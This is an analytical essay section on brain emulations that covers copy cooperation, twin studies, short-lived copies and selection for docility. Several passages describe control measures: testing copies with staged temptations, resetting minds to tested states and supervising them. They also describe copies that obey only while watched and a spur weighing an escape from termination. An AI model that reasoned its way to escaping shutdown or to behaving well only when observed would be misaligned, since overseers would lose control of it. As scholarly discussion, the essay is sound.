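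The best time for Ruth to secure cooperation is before the copying, when she does not yet know which speed she will have. If she thinks she is equally likely to become either copy, she has a selfish reason to bind both to cooperate, as with the labels A and B. A private resolution may not be enough, because B would have to keep it for 82 subjective years for it to last one physical month. A contract or a program that controls the buttons would be safer.

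### Speed, status and conflict

Hanson expects ems to pay for speed partly to out-think one another. On Overcoming Bias, he argues that the more important a negotiation is, the more an em gains from having the faster mind. He concludes that leaders would run faster than the people they lead, and that fast ems would tend to be richer, win more arguments and have higher status. But much of this gain is a loss for someone else. If both sides in a negotiation double their speed, both pay twice as much per physical hour and neither has more time than the other.

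He also expects speeds to cluster, because ems who often talk to each other benefit from running at similar speeds. He estimates that each cluster would run about eight times faster than the one below and form a distinct social class. An em negotiating with someone one class above her would have one hour to think for every eight the other had.

In Hanson's account, subordinates speed up temporarily to meet their boss, so they aren't at a disadvantage in speed during the meeting. But he thinks they might also have to give the boss direct access to their emotional expressions, while the boss's feelings stay hidden. The boss could then predict them more easily than they could predict the boss, even at equal speed. If the boss and a subordinate were both copies of Ruth, the boss could compare what she saw with her own memories, while the subordinate would have much less evidence of what the boss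 was feeling.

Differences in speed could also make relations between ems and humans more dangerous. A critic of Hanson's forecast at Econlib (2016) argues that a small risk of war in each em generation adds up to a very high risk in each human one. If generations last equally long in subjective time, a thousand generations of kilo-ems pass during one human generation. With a risk of only 0.1 per cent in each, and each independent of the rest, the chance of at least one war is

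1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

The chance of war would be lower on Hanson's own timetable, between 4 and 8 per cent, because he expects the em era to last only a year or two before something else replaces it. That is enough time for perhaps 40 to 80 generations of 25 subjective years. The critic adds that the risk per generation would probably rise as ems developed an identity and a social network separate from those of humans. A human-speed copy of Ruth would be in an awkward position in such a war, because she would have the same origin as the fast ems but live at the same pace as humans.

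## Copies of one em live apart for years

Suppose the technician copies Ruth perfectly and runs both copies at the same speed on identical machines. One copy takes a job negotiating contracts for a property company, and the other looks after retired ems. They do not meet for ten subjective years. Then each sits down in one of the two rooms with the two buttons and, as before, wants the hours off work for herself.

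The copying changed nothing, and neither machine has made an error since. In one sense the two still share a policy, since each would have become the other if they had swapped jobs on the first morning, but each has since had a different decade of experience. The negotiator may trust people less than the carer does, or want free time more, or a colleague may have persuaded her to accept causal decision theory. Any of these could lead her to press a different button than the carer.

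### Why values change

*AGI and Lock-in* lists four main reasons why people's values change. Their bodies change, for example through hunger; they get older; other people press them to adopt certain values; and they learn new facts or consider new arguments. These tendencies probably exist at least partly because they helped our ancestors. Humans pursue rough goals that tended to lead to many descendants, rather than aiming directly at having as many as possible, and the most useful goals depended on a person's age, health and the people around them. An em made from a human brain would inherit these tendencies.

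Age alone should not make the two Ruths differ much, since both are ten years older. Their simulated bodies might, because two employers could choose different settings for hunger and tiredness. Social pressure is probably more important. Hanson expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly. He also thinks most ems will feel so secure in their clan (all the copies of one scanned person) that they will put more energy into identifying with their job and team.

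Error correction cannot prevent any of this, because it protects only against mistakes in storing data or running a program. If a client cheats the negotiator and she becomes warier, her program is still running correctly. Three machines running her in parallel and voting on every step would all produce the same change.

This would matter less for a mind that kept its goals separate from everything else, for instance as an explicit formula for scoring outcomes, because it could learn facts and skills without changing its goals. But *AGI and Lock-in* points out that human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, which learning also changes. A goal can also lead to different choices when the concepts in it shift. Ruth may always have wanted the best for her family. After ten years among ems, the carer might count other copies of herself as family and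 the negotiator might not, though neither decided to care about something new.

### Drift and learning

Ruth would have welcomed some of these changes. Value drift is change that a person's earlier self would not have endorsed, and it can be hard to tell from learning. Suppose that Ruth hated lying when the technician copied her. Ten years later, the copy who works as a negotiator lets clients keep believing false things if it helps her close a deal, and the copy who works as a carer sometimes tells a confused retiree that an old friend will visit tomorrow.

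*AGI and Lock-in* gives three grounds for suspecting drift. The clearest is that the later values plainly contradict explicit earlier ones, as would be the case if Ruth had sworn never to deceive anyone for money and a later copy was willing to. The second is that the earlier self, if given a short and accurate account of what the later self wants, would be confident that her later self had abandoned a rule she had never wanted broken. An operator could test this by starting the file saved on the night of the copying and asking her. She might forgive the carer and be appalled by the negotiator. The third is that the later self's judgement depends on something she herself considers irrelevant, such as the order in which she heard the arguments.

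The saved Ruth could be wrong, however, because she has never looked after a confused retiree and her verdict might depend on how somebody words the account. One remedy is to start many copies of her, give each a different summary, and let them discuss it. An institution mainly concerned with preventing drift could also keep its members away from unsettling ideas, but that would prevent much learning too.

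Comparing copies who have lived apart is also a way to test their views. If both Ruths have encountered much the same facts and arguments in a different order and now disagree, the order probably mattered. If they agree despite very different lives, they may have learned something. But their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers, because they started with the same blind spots and the same flattery could have misled both.

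Learning can make copies decide differently as much as drift can. If the negotiator has found that people in her business often break promises, and the carer has found that people in hers seldom do, the two could press different buttons even though both may be right about their own surroundings.

### Identical twins

Nobody can observe two copies of a person after ten years, but psychologists have studied identical twins. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 pairs of identical twins and 37 pairs of fraternal twins, aged from almost 11 to 82, play a prisoner's dilemma. The identical twins cooperated more often than the fraternal twins and were better at sustaining cooperation.

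So people who closely resemble each other tend to cooperate in this kind of game, which is encouraging for copies. But identical twins might cooperate because they think alike, because they are fond of each other, or because each expects the other to retaliate later in the game. Segal and Hershberger looked for the reason by comparing the twins' choices with how similar their IQs were and how close they felt. Isolating the effect of thinking alike, though, requires twins who are not playing against each other.

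Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues (2015), in *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, came closer to that. They seated twins on opposite sides of a hall and assigned everyone to anonymous groups of four. Each player had 20 points and could invest any number. The experimenters multiplied the group's total by 1.6 and shared it equally, so a player got back only 0.4 points for each point she invested. Among 98 pairs of identical twins, the correlation between twins' investments was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. It rose to 0.21 when players could base their choice on what the others had invested and the others had invested nearly everything.

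In this game, then, one twin's choice was a very weak guide to the other's. Twins resemble each other more in some other respects. *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms*, a review, reports a correlation between identical twins of 0.13 in the United States and 0.25 in Sweden in a game about trusting a partner with money. *Substantial Heritability Underlies Fairness Norm Adaptation Capability and its Neural Basis* reports much higher correlations for ideas of fairness, with 0.62 for what identical twins considered fair at the outset and 0.57 for how quickly they adjusted that standard with experience.

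All these figures probably underestimate how alike two copies would be. Twins share their genes and usually their home, but they never had the same memories or half-finished thoughts. The two Ruths were one person until they were copied, and ten years of separate work would not erase the decades before the copying.

Twins are also good at giving the same answer when they try to. McGuire, Marelich and colleagues (2014), in *Meeting of minds*, gave a questionnaire to 43 identical and 34 fraternal pairs, who answered it once for themselves and once trying to match their twin. Identical twins matched more often than fraternal twins, and both kinds matched more often when they tried to. Niculae, Segal and Marelich (2020), in *Twin Study of Tacit Coordination*, found the same with requests such as "name a book". In *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins*, which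 covered children aged 7 to 13, identical twins also agreed more than unrelated children of the same age raised as siblings, so growing up together does not fully explain the agreement.

Copies could do better still, because they could choose something both remember from before the copying. This would help the Ruths if they had to meet in a city without having agreed on a place. It would help less in the prisoner's dilemma, because each is tempted to defect even if she knows what the other will do.

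### How often people change their own minds

Comparing a person with herself a few years earlier is in some ways a better model of two copies than comparing twins, because copies also start with the same brain. In *Temporal stability and psychological foundations of cooperation preferences*, Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok (2012) had 72 people play a game much like Hiraishi's three times over five months. Each player stated how much she would give for every possible average contribution by the others. The researchers called players conditional cooperators if they gave more when others did, free riders if they never gave anything, and "others" if they fitted neither description.

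The share of each type in the group hardly changed over the three rounds, with 56 to 60 per cent conditional cooperators and 19 to 25 per cent free riders each time. But many individuals switched category. From one round to the next, about ten weeks later, 66 per cent stayed in the same category, compared with about 43 per cent expected by chance. Half stayed in the same category in all three rounds, compared with about 21 per cent expected by chance. Surprisingly, more than half of the initial free riders had switched by the second round.

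An earlier experiment suggests that those ten weeks did not cause the switching. Volk and colleagues report that Muller and others had 60 people play a comparable game five times in a single session, and that 67 per cent stayed in the same category from each game to the next. People switched as often within one session as they did over ten weeks, so most of the switching is unlikely to reflect a change in what they value. It could come from mood, confusion about the rules, curiosity, or having no settled view.

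They also describe an experiment by Brosig and colleagues that used a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves after the other. The same people played it three times, a month apart, and 43 per cent gave the same response every time. All of these players were selfish, so copies of them might match each other perfectly, but only by always defecting.

The longest study, *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures* (Frei, Wehrli and colleagues, 2025), followed Americans for four years. It started with 1,009 people, and about 400 were still taking part at the end. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide some money with another. They also made six choices about how to divide points with a stranger, which together give a score called social value orientation.

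| Choice or trait | Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Investing without knowing what others give | Identical twins | 0.05 |
| Investing when others give nearly everything | Identical twins | 0.21 |
| Initial standard of fairness | Identical twins | 0.62 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Same person two years later | 0.33 |
| Dictator game | Same person two years later | 0.45 |
| Social value orientation | Same person two years later | 0.64 |
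| Social value orientation | Same person four years later | 0.58 |

A single choice is a noisier measure than a score based on six, which explains some of the difference between the games and social value orientation. The pattern also holds outside the United States. *Extending the cooperative phenotype* (2017), with more than 7,000 participants in four countries, found that people who cooperate in one game tend to cooperate in others, and that cooperation was about equally stable over time in Norway and the United States.

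If people cooperate equally often on both occasions, the correlation for the prisoner's dilemma equals the chance that someone cooperates on one occasion if she cooperates on the other, minus the chance that she does so if she defects on the other. In Ruth's game, evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends cooperating if the corresponding difference between copies is above ⅓. If a copy resembled Ruth only as much as people resemble themselves two years later, EDT would rate cooperating and defecting almost equally.

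Even that may be too generous, because part of the correlation comes from fixed habits, and a match that comes from habit gives Ruth no reason to cooperate. None of these experiments measured how much someone who knows herself well learns from her own choice.

### Whether minds set with age

Hanson believes that brains grow inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, so within a few subjective centuries ems could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. He supports this by analogy, arguing in *Why Does Software Rot?* on Overcoming Bias that systems which adapt to one context tend to become fragile and harder to adapt to another. He sees this in human and animal brains, software, product designs, species and single cells. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire replied that old software need not decay, citing the web server program Apache.

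A more serious problem, raised by a commenter on Overcoming Bias' *Can you think of exceptions?*, is that old people's minds may slow down simply because their cells wear out, as muscle and liver cells do even though their tasks never change. An em would not wear out this way unless its builders simulated that too. Every human brain with decades of experience has also aged biologically, so human evidence cannot separate the effects of experience from those of ageing. Hanson has since described his figure of a few centuries as a guess.

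Ten years is short compared with the three centuries a kilo-em would live through in about 110 days. Well before those centuries were over, ageing could affect how copies treat each other. On Hanson's account, older ems would prefer peace to excitement, form stronger attachments, lie less, and be more trusting and agreeable. Agreeableness is associated with cooperation. Volk and colleagues estimated that the least agreeable person in their experiment had a 13 per cent chance of being a conditional cooperator, compared with 63 per cent for an average person and 86 per cent for the most agreeable.

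The four-year study gives less support to the idea that people mellow. Older participants were slightly more generous than younger ones, but individuals became slightly more selfish over the study. Frei and colleagues suggest that participants may have grown used to the task, and that the age groups may differ because they belong to different generations.

They also found that older people's scores changed less. If this holds for ems, two copies who part at 50 will grow apart more slowly than two who part at 20. Hanson expects most working ems to be 50 or older in subjective years, which would help copies stay similar. But copies who have become inflexible after a century apart would also find it harder to grow alike again.

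### How the match probability might fall

While the two Ruths run identically, the match probability *q* is 1. The human studies suggest that it would fall in two stages once their experiences differ. The first drop might take hours or days, as passing moods and stray thoughts could lead the copies to choose differently wherever Ruth has no settled view. The second would take years and come from lasting changes in values, beliefs and ways of deciding.

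Human figures need adjusting before we can use them as a guide to the slow part. Someone who takes a test twice, two years apart, has had two years to change, while two copies who separated two years ago have had two years each. If their lives changed them independently, they differ by four years of change. By this reckoning, the Ruths' ten years apart correspond to twenty years in one person's life. Changes they share, such as those that come with age, do not count.

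Statisticians have models for declines of this shape. Bagaini et al. (2025) used one to study how stable people's attitudes to risk are. It separates lasting differences between people from measurement error and lets correlations fall unevenly over time. A simple version for copies might be

*d* = *m* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *k*²ᵗ)

Here *d* is the difference that has to exceed ⅓ in Ruth's game, and *t* is the number of years since the copies separated. The quick drop reduces *d* from 1 to *m*. A share *s* of what remains never changes, and a fraction *k* of the rest survives each year of one copy's life. The exponent is 2*t* because both copies change.

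These invented numbers show how much the type of decision could matter. Suppose *s* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.9. For a question on which Ruth has firm views, *m* might be 0.8. After ten years *d* is still 0.45, and it never falls below 0.4, so EDT always recommends cooperating. For a question on which she wavers, *m* might be 0.4, and *d* falls below ⅓ after about two years.

Over the years, copies could also drift apart faster on some kinds of decisions than on others. In the four-year study, people were fairly consistent about whether to consider a stranger's interests at all. Their choices between helping and harming the stranger correlated at 0.55 over the full period. They were much less consistent about how generous to be, with a correlation of 0.24 for choices between treating the stranger's interests as equal to their own and putting the stranger first. After ten years, the Ruths might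 still agree that one should not ruin somebody for a small gain, but disagree about how much to give a colleague in need.

Their jobs would matter too. The negotiator decides every day whether to trust someone, and later finds out whether she was right. Her views on trust will probably change faster than her taste in music, which her work doesn't affect. The game with the buttons also depends on trust, so this change could make the game harder for the pair.

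Copies could deliberately slow the decline. In Overcoming Bias' *Help Me Imagine*, Hanson considers groups of copies who synchronise their lives, down to the films they see and the dinners they eat, so that each group can learn more from what happens to the others. He notes that groups can be too similar, since an exact copy doing exactly the same things has almost nothing to teach. Synchronised copies would also keep *q* high, but they would lose the variety that makes having several of them useful.

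### When a copy stops counting as oneself

Ruth may also cooperate because she cares about the other copy, and that concern could fade independently of how closely the two match. Hanson leaves open whether copies would lose their sense of shared identity gradually, as they became more different, or suddenly. He thinks ems would treat the moment of copying as important to who they are.

An observer could tell the two possibilities apart by when the copies stop helping each other. Suppose that each Ruth at first values the other's gains as much as her own, and that this concern shrinks by 5 per cent a year. In the game with the buttons, a Ruth who follows causal decision theory would stop cooperating after about 21 years, when her concern falls below the one third that cooperation requires. But until about year 45 she would keep doing favours that cost her one hour and save the other copy ten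 hours. If identity instead vanished at a threshold, she would stop cooperating and stop doing these favours at about the same time.

The copies might still care somewhat about each other for moral reasons. Oesterheld suggests that ems could come to believe the clan matters more morally than its individual members, much as many people care more about preserving a species than about each animal in it. A Ruth with that view could care about the other copy without seeing her as herself, or even liking her.

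### What could keep a clan together

Hanson predicts that ems will trust their clans more than people now trust their families or identical twins. Copies can trust each other without making the same choices. The negotiator remembers what tempted them both at thirty and what they could not bring themselves to do, so she can judge the carer's character better than any outsider. Hanson also expects ems to record their lives, so the carer could show her recordings of the last ten years.

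Reputation would add a more selfish motive. In Hanson's forecast, each of the thousand or so most successful clans has a single well-known name, so if one Ruth cheats an employer, every Ruth may find it harder to get work. The cheat herself bears only a tiny part of that loss, so the clan would have to punish her. Hanson expects clans to be jointly liable for what their members do, which would give them good reason to punish cheats.

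He also expects them to share finances. To see how far this would help, suppose that the buttons pay money instead of hours, in the same amounts, and that a clan of *N* members collects a share *s* of everyone's earnings and divides it equally. A Ruth who defects gains 1 and costs the other copy 3, so together they earn 2 less. She keeps 1 − *s* of her gain, but her payment from the common fund falls by 2*s*/*N*. Cooperating is therefore in her own interest if

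*s* > *N* / (*N* + 2)

If two copies share only with each other, the clan has to collect more than half of their earnings. That threshold rises to 83 per cent for ten copies and 99.8 per cent for a thousand. Shared finances could keep a small team together even without *q* or affection. In a large clan, shared finances would work only if members also watched one another.

Clans could also keep their members out of situations like Ruth's game. Copies would often be rivals for the same jobs because they have the same talents. Hanson thinks clans would discourage members from competing or arguing, and would negotiate over work as a group. Ems might also admit only one member of each clan to any social setting, to avoid complicated relationships. The negotiator and the carer might then go decades without facing a choice in which one could gain at the other's expense.

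Outsiders would have less reason to welcome this loyalty. Hanson warns that nepotism would be a bigger problem among clans than it is among families today, and that ems would need strong rules against it. If the property company sent the negotiator to bargain with a firm represented by another Ruth, the company might worry that the two Ruths would put each other's interests ahead of their employers'.

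## Short-lived copies are made from a saved state and then ended

The negotiator and the carer grew apart over ten years, but an employer could instead run each of Ruth's copies for only an hour. Suppose that Ruth sleeps well, agrees to the day's work, and lets the technician save her file at eight on Monday morning. She then goes on with her life and collects the pay. The technician starts a thousand copies from the saved state, each copy checks one contract, and at nine the technician ends them all. On Tuesday the technician starts a thousand more from the same file. Each of these believes it is Monday until she sees a calendar, and she too is never more than an hour older than the Ruth who agreed to the work.

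Hanson calls such copies spurs and expects them to do most of the work in an em economy, at a half or a third of the usual cost. Much of this saving can come from not running workers while they rest. An em who works 12 hours a day occupies hardware for 24, whereas a spur works for as long as she exists. Spurs are also fresh, which matters because work is tiring: Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes Hanson's figure that mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent per minute of work, or 6 per cent per hour.

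The review gives the example of a surgeon whose operations are unrelated. The hospital saves her state after one good night's sleep, ends each copy when it tires, and starts the next operation with a fresh one, so she never needs to sleep again. Or an em could spend every day on holiday while a thousand copies of it work. Each copy would remember a life of almost constant holidays, though 99.9 per cent of the ems would be working.

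### From spurs to superorganisms

Shulman starts from the same gain in productivity. An employer could save an em's state regularly, find the state in which it works best, and use copies of that state for every short task. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. For a longer job, a copy could first learn what the job requires, and the employer could then save that copy's state and start more copies from it.

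The next step is to test a few copies by questioning them, staging temptations for them and watching their software run. All copies from one state begin with the same motives and loyalties, so an employer can learn about the rest from these tests. This knowledge would normally go out of date as the copies had different experiences, so Shulman proposes ending each copy before its values can diverge. The employer then has any number of workers with the same tested motives, and they can work together even where no law compels them to.

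Shulman calls a group of related ems a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The members may disagree about whether they survive being ended. One may believe that she survives in the next copy. Another may believe that she dies but accept it, like a soldier willing to give her life for her country a hundred million times, though she would accept this only if other copies took up her projects.

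Competition would then favour such groups. If employers keep making copies until wages barely cover the cost of hardware, ems who refuse to be ended will be too expensive to run. A superorganism could also trust its members not to make unlicensed copies, so it could recover the cost of training them without relying on the courts. A country could ban these practices, but if economies doubled every few weeks, it would soon fall behind countries that allowed them.

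Shulman illustrates how differently a superorganism might behave by imagining two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other but loses 90 per cent of its own members to retaliation. Self-concerned individuals would each face a 90 per cent chance of death. For a superorganism, he argues, the loss is no worse than everyday deletion, because it can build new hardware from the spoils of war and fill it with copies. If it doubled every month, as Hanson expects the em economy to do, it would return to full size in a little over three months.

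The example assumes the saved files survive. If they do, self-concerned ems with archive copies might not regard the strike as death either, so the two powers may differ less than Shulman suggests. The superorganism would also lose what its members had learned since they were last archived, and Hanson expects ems to fear the destruction of war even if they do not fear death. Still, a threat to kill a group's members is a weak deterrent if they don't mind dying and the group can replace them.

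Shulman thinks the same abilities could help keep the peace. Two hostile states could enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams of copies from both sides. Regularly returning the inspectors to a saved state would erase any military secrets they had seen, and allowing them only short, public messages would stop them passing secrets on in code. A government could also have one trusted copy watching every resident, either to protect a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent.

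### Whether a spur still agrees at five to nine

At eight o'clock every spur remembers agreeing to end. An hour of reading contracts is unlikely to change Ruth's values much, so ending the copies early protects well against slow drift. But even a shorter life would not prevent the sudden reversal in Dai's example of the selfish copies. A selfish Ruth likes the plan on Monday morning because she will collect the pay for a thousand hours' work. Once a spur reads the label on her screen and learns that she is one of the copies who will end at nine, she knows that the money will go to somebody else, and she changes her mind.

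If Ruth agreed because she wants the contracts checked and does not mind who checks them, the label gives a spur no reason to reconsider. Shulman's superorganisms need members who think this way, or who regard the surviving Ruth as themselves.

Slate Star Codex describes a retirement plan in which thousands of copies pool their savings. On the day they retire, one copy chosen at random survives and the rest disappear. The survivor has thousands of times what she could have saved alone. A selfish em might accept this gamble before the draw, but every loser would want to back out afterwards.

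An employer who always uses the same saved state knows how earlier copies behaved in their last five minutes. If 10,000 spurs have ended without resisting, and they behaved typically and independently of one another, the employer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 would resist. In a workforce of a million, that could still be about 300 spurs. But the spurs may not behave independently. A rumour that the firm has cheated Ruth of her pay might persuade one spur to stop work, and it would probably persuade every other spur who heard it, because they all have the same mind. A firm that employed a thousand different people would be less likely to lose them all at once.

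### Forgetting an hour or dying

Hanson expects ems to see a spur as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, and not to think of its end as death. Shulman similarly compares the end of a short-lived copy to waking up with no memory of a night of carousing.

People who oppose scanning and copying usually disagree. Fight Aging!'s *The Slow Death of the Self* describes their view that a copy of the self is a separate individual, which would mean that ending a spur kills someone. The comparison with a night out also overlooks a difference. The drinker at midnight is the person who wakes up the next morning, but the spur at one minute to nine has no next morning, and the Ruth who lives on parted from her at eight. Hanson could answer that nobody the next morning remembers midnight either, so the two cases are alike if memory and character are what matter in survival. Whether they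 are depends on one's theory of personal identity. Readers of Overcoming Bias disagree too, and one holds that destroying an em is murder only if no other instance is left.

A spur is more tempted to escape if she thinks of ending as death than if she thinks of it as forgetting. Suppose an attempt succeeds one time in a thousand and would give her another 40 subjective years, or about 350,000 hours. If she thinks of ending as death, an attempt gains her 350 hours of life on average. If she thinks of it as forgetting, she already has those 40 years as the Ruth who lives on, and escape would save only her memory of the past hour. An attempt then saves her less than four seconds of memory on average.

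The first spur has so little time left that a threat to end her early would hardly deter her. The employer could offer her a slow retirement instead, which Hanson considers very cheap. At a thousandth of human speed, a retired spur would cost about a thousandth as much to run and experience one hour every six weeks. But a firm that retired a thousand spurs a day would add the cost of one full-speed em every day, and after 42 days its retired spurs would cost as much to run as its working ones.

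Even a spur who isn't thinking of escaping may stop trying. Suppose that slacking spares her one unit of effort and costs the Ruth who lives on two units of pay. If she follows causal decision theory, she will work properly only if she values Ruth's gains at more than half her own. If she follows evidential decision theory and is sure that all thousand spurs will choose alike, she compares one unit for herself with 2,000 for Ruth. She will work properly if she values Ruth's gains at more than 1/2,000 of her own, assuming she doesn't care about the other spurs' effort. Spurs have little use for promises or reputations, but they have had only an hour to become different, so they can rely on choosing alike more than most copies can.

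Spurs that can be relied on to end can also handle secrets. Hanson describes a "safe", a sealed system that lets out only a single yes or no. If Ruth wants to convince a business partner without revealing what she knows, each of them puts a spur in the safe. Ruth's spur tells the partner's spur everything, and the safe reveals only whether the partner's spur agrees. Police could similarly send spurs to search private records and report only crimes.

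### Hanson's reply to Shulman

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that shared values would do as much as Shulman supposes, because agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. For example, two copies with the same goal may both fail to press a button because each expects the other not to press it. Hanson adds that values are closely shared at small scales, as in organisms and firms, but much less so in species and nations.

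Shulman's paper contains a partial answer. His copies start with the same memories and way of reasoning as well as the same values, so each has a good idea of what the others expect, and Ruth can decide before the copying who will do what. This helps less over time, because a thousand copies in a thousand offices will soon know different things, and they can't work out what the others have found out just from having the same values.

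Hanson also suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that every part of a large system could easily share. In real minds, he says, values may be hard to separate from everything else. Parts of a system that adapt to different circumstances may come to have different values, and detecting and correcting the differences could take a lot of effort. This is a weak objection to Shulman's plan for spurs, because he would copy the whole mind and later replace that copy with a fresh one made from the same state, so nobody would need to find the values in it. But the objection applies to any em that has to keep what it learns.

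Many copies would have to keep running, because, as Hanson points out in a comment on Econlib, workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. If a thousand spurs (short-lived copies) each learn something about a client and then end, the firm keeps only what they wrote down. If they live on and specialise, there may be no way to merge them into one mind that has everything they learned. The em (emulated mind) who is best on average may also be worse at each particular job than a specialist.

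Shulman could reply that the firm would save states as its ems learned and use the best-trained ones as templates for the next copies. But each new template has had more experiences, so its values may have changed, and the firm would have to test it again. If the firm had 100 kinds of job and made a new template for each one every week, it would have to test 5,200 states a year.

*AGI and Lock-in* recommends frequently resetting minds to a well-tested state when their tasks need little context. For longer tasks, it suggests that other minds with less context supervise the worker and keep testing it. The supervisors might not be able to judge every decision, but they could prevent catastrophic ones. Saved states go out of date. In a society of kilo-ems, a file saved a month ago lacks about 82 years of news. Each spur might spend much of her hour catching up from a summary, and whoever wrote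 it would influence all of them.

Finally, Hanson objects that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains. An em could agree before being copied that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not feed them, and they did not need a superorganism to cope with this. Such contracts would favour people who accept these terms peacefully, but Hanson thinks this would take much less selection than creating loyal devotion to a group. Ems would need property rights anyway, to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them.

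He is probably right about ending the copies, since a technician can stop a program whether or not it still agrees. Shulman's case is stronger where courts can't help, as with treaties between states or copying that nobody can trace. Contracts are also a poor way to get careful work from a spur who will be gone before anyone checks the results.

Hanson and Shulman disagree most about scale. Hanson accepts that workers copied from one highly trained em would find it somewhat easier to coordinate, but sees no reason to expect the same of a whole civilisation. He also argues that evolution has long shaped people to be loyal team members, so making them more loyal would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility. Shulman hopes that experiments on millions of copies would find improvements. Neither has direct evidence. Shulman's argument is strongest for short, repetitive tasks and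 weakens the more a group has to learn.

### How selection changes values without changing anyone's mind

The values of the em population can change even if every copy is perfect and no individual em changes its values. Suppose technicians scan 100 people, and 99 of them refuse to make short-lived copies. The other agrees and is copied to fill a thousand jobs. The share of ems willing to make short-lived copies then rises from 1 per cent to 91 per cent.

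*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes how copies of a few people could come to dominate a labour market. A contract lawyer who has become an em makes a copy of herself if she expects it to earn enough for its life to be worth living, even if it must first borrow the price of its hardware. She keeps copying herself until wages fall to the lowest she would accept. Most lawyers might reject this reasoning, but if even a few accept it, copies of one person could soon make up a large share of all contract lawyers. Human values evolve slowly because children take years to grow up, but ems can start work at once, so their numbers could grow as fast as factories could make the hardware. Hanson concludes that most ems would value life even when it was hard or short.

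Oesterheld likewise expects strong selection against ems unwilling to make short-lived copies, and in favour of those who think a life with little leisure is worth living. The ems selected would probably still want at least one of their copies to survive. He thinks ems would be less likely than humans to resent having been created, because a copy of themselves made the decision. Employers would also select for productivity and intelligence. Productive people tend to be conscientious and emotionally stable, and intelligent people tend to be more cooperative, patient and law-abiding.

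Some changes on Oesterheld's list do not depend on selection and could happen within a single em. He suggests, for example, that ems might care more about animals because they have no reason to farm them, and might identify strongly with the jobs they were created for. He says that arguments like those behind his list should shift probabilities by single percentage points at most. He also expects more regulation than Hanson does, which could weaken selection.

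An employer can also select among different states of the same person. Volk and colleagues found that about a third of their participants changed to a different category of cooperator from one round to the next. If Ruth varies as much, a firm with a year of her saved states could test them all and copy only the one in which she was most generous. Although each copy would really be Ruth, the copies would make her seem more generous than she usually is.

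### Caplan's docile ems

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, thinks selection would go much further. In his Econlib review, he objects that Hanson predicts how ems will behave by analogy with ordinary people, while also saying employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asks why they wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. In a 2016 Econlib follow-up, he says the whole analysis depends on who gets emulated, and that if he is right about this, at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details are wrong.

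Caplan (2016) later argued that most humans will not see ems as human, so the law will not protect them. He expects humans to control at first which brains they copy and the conditions in which the copies wake up, and out of self-interest to choose docile people and treat the copies as slaves. An owner could make a few dozen copies, offer them life-or-death incentives, see how much they can do, and then threaten all later copies with terrible pain if they do less. He sees little risk of rebellion, because owners will have bred ems for docility much as farmers breed animals. In Bet On It's *Robin's Turing Test*, he adds that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't need to spend resources on frightening them.

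In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson grants that ems may be more submissive than workers today but argues that they would still be recognisably human. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we can still understand them by analogy with ourselves. Hanson thinks threats of pain work only for the most routine and physical labour. He thinks ems are best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive, and nobody motivates those people by torture. He also expects low em wages to remove most of the profit from owning slaves.

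The first people scanned may have some power to resist. Hanson notes in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so those people must either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. *3. Uploading* argues that hardly anyone would volunteer to become a slave, except perhaps as the only way to escape death. But this protects people only until someone buys or steals their files and can copy them without asking again.

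Caplan's point about selection is stronger than his predictions about slavery. Hanson himself expects employers to copy a small elite, so we can't assume ems will have average people's values. But employers who select for productivity will not always get docile workers. A commenter under Caplan's post points out that if a human owner checks on ems once a day, the ems live through several years between checks. Ems who run a business for that long without supervision need initiative, so an owner who copied only obedient people might lose to a competitor who did not.

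Docility would not make copies cooperate with each other either. An obedient Ruth would defect against her copy if her employer told her to. Docility is also hard to select for, because an em may obey only while she thinks somebody is watching.

### Altering an em

Besides selecting among existing ems, engineers could alter them. Shulman suggests that they could change an em's software to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects most experiments to leave the em impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. The engineers would delete the failures and copy the successes. Oesterheld mentions that tweaks might also make ems more thoughtful or friendly.

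Two Ruths with the same alteration could still match each other perfectly, but an altered Ruth and an unaltered one might choose differently from the start, even with the same memories. If engineers reduce Ruth's fear of ending and she then agrees to become a spur, they have learned little about whether the original Ruth would have agreed. To find out, they would have to start her archived file and ask her.

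Repeated training and selection could make an em as unlike the original as directly editing its software would. Suppose a firm trains a thousand copies of Ruth in slightly different ways, keeps the most obedient one, makes a thousand copies of her, and repeats this for twenty rounds. Each copy changes only through ordinary learning. But if the outcome of each round is independent, a single copy who went through all twenty rounds of training would have about one chance in 10⁶⁰ of being the most obedient of the thousand every time.

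Shulman worries that competition could force firms to adopt changes that raise productivity but risk driving ems insane or changing their values. He warns that this could eventually produce a population that earlier humans and ems would have considered devoid of value. He recommends selecting, testing and training the first ems carefully, while humans can still influence what they are like.

### The moral objection to ending and resetting minds

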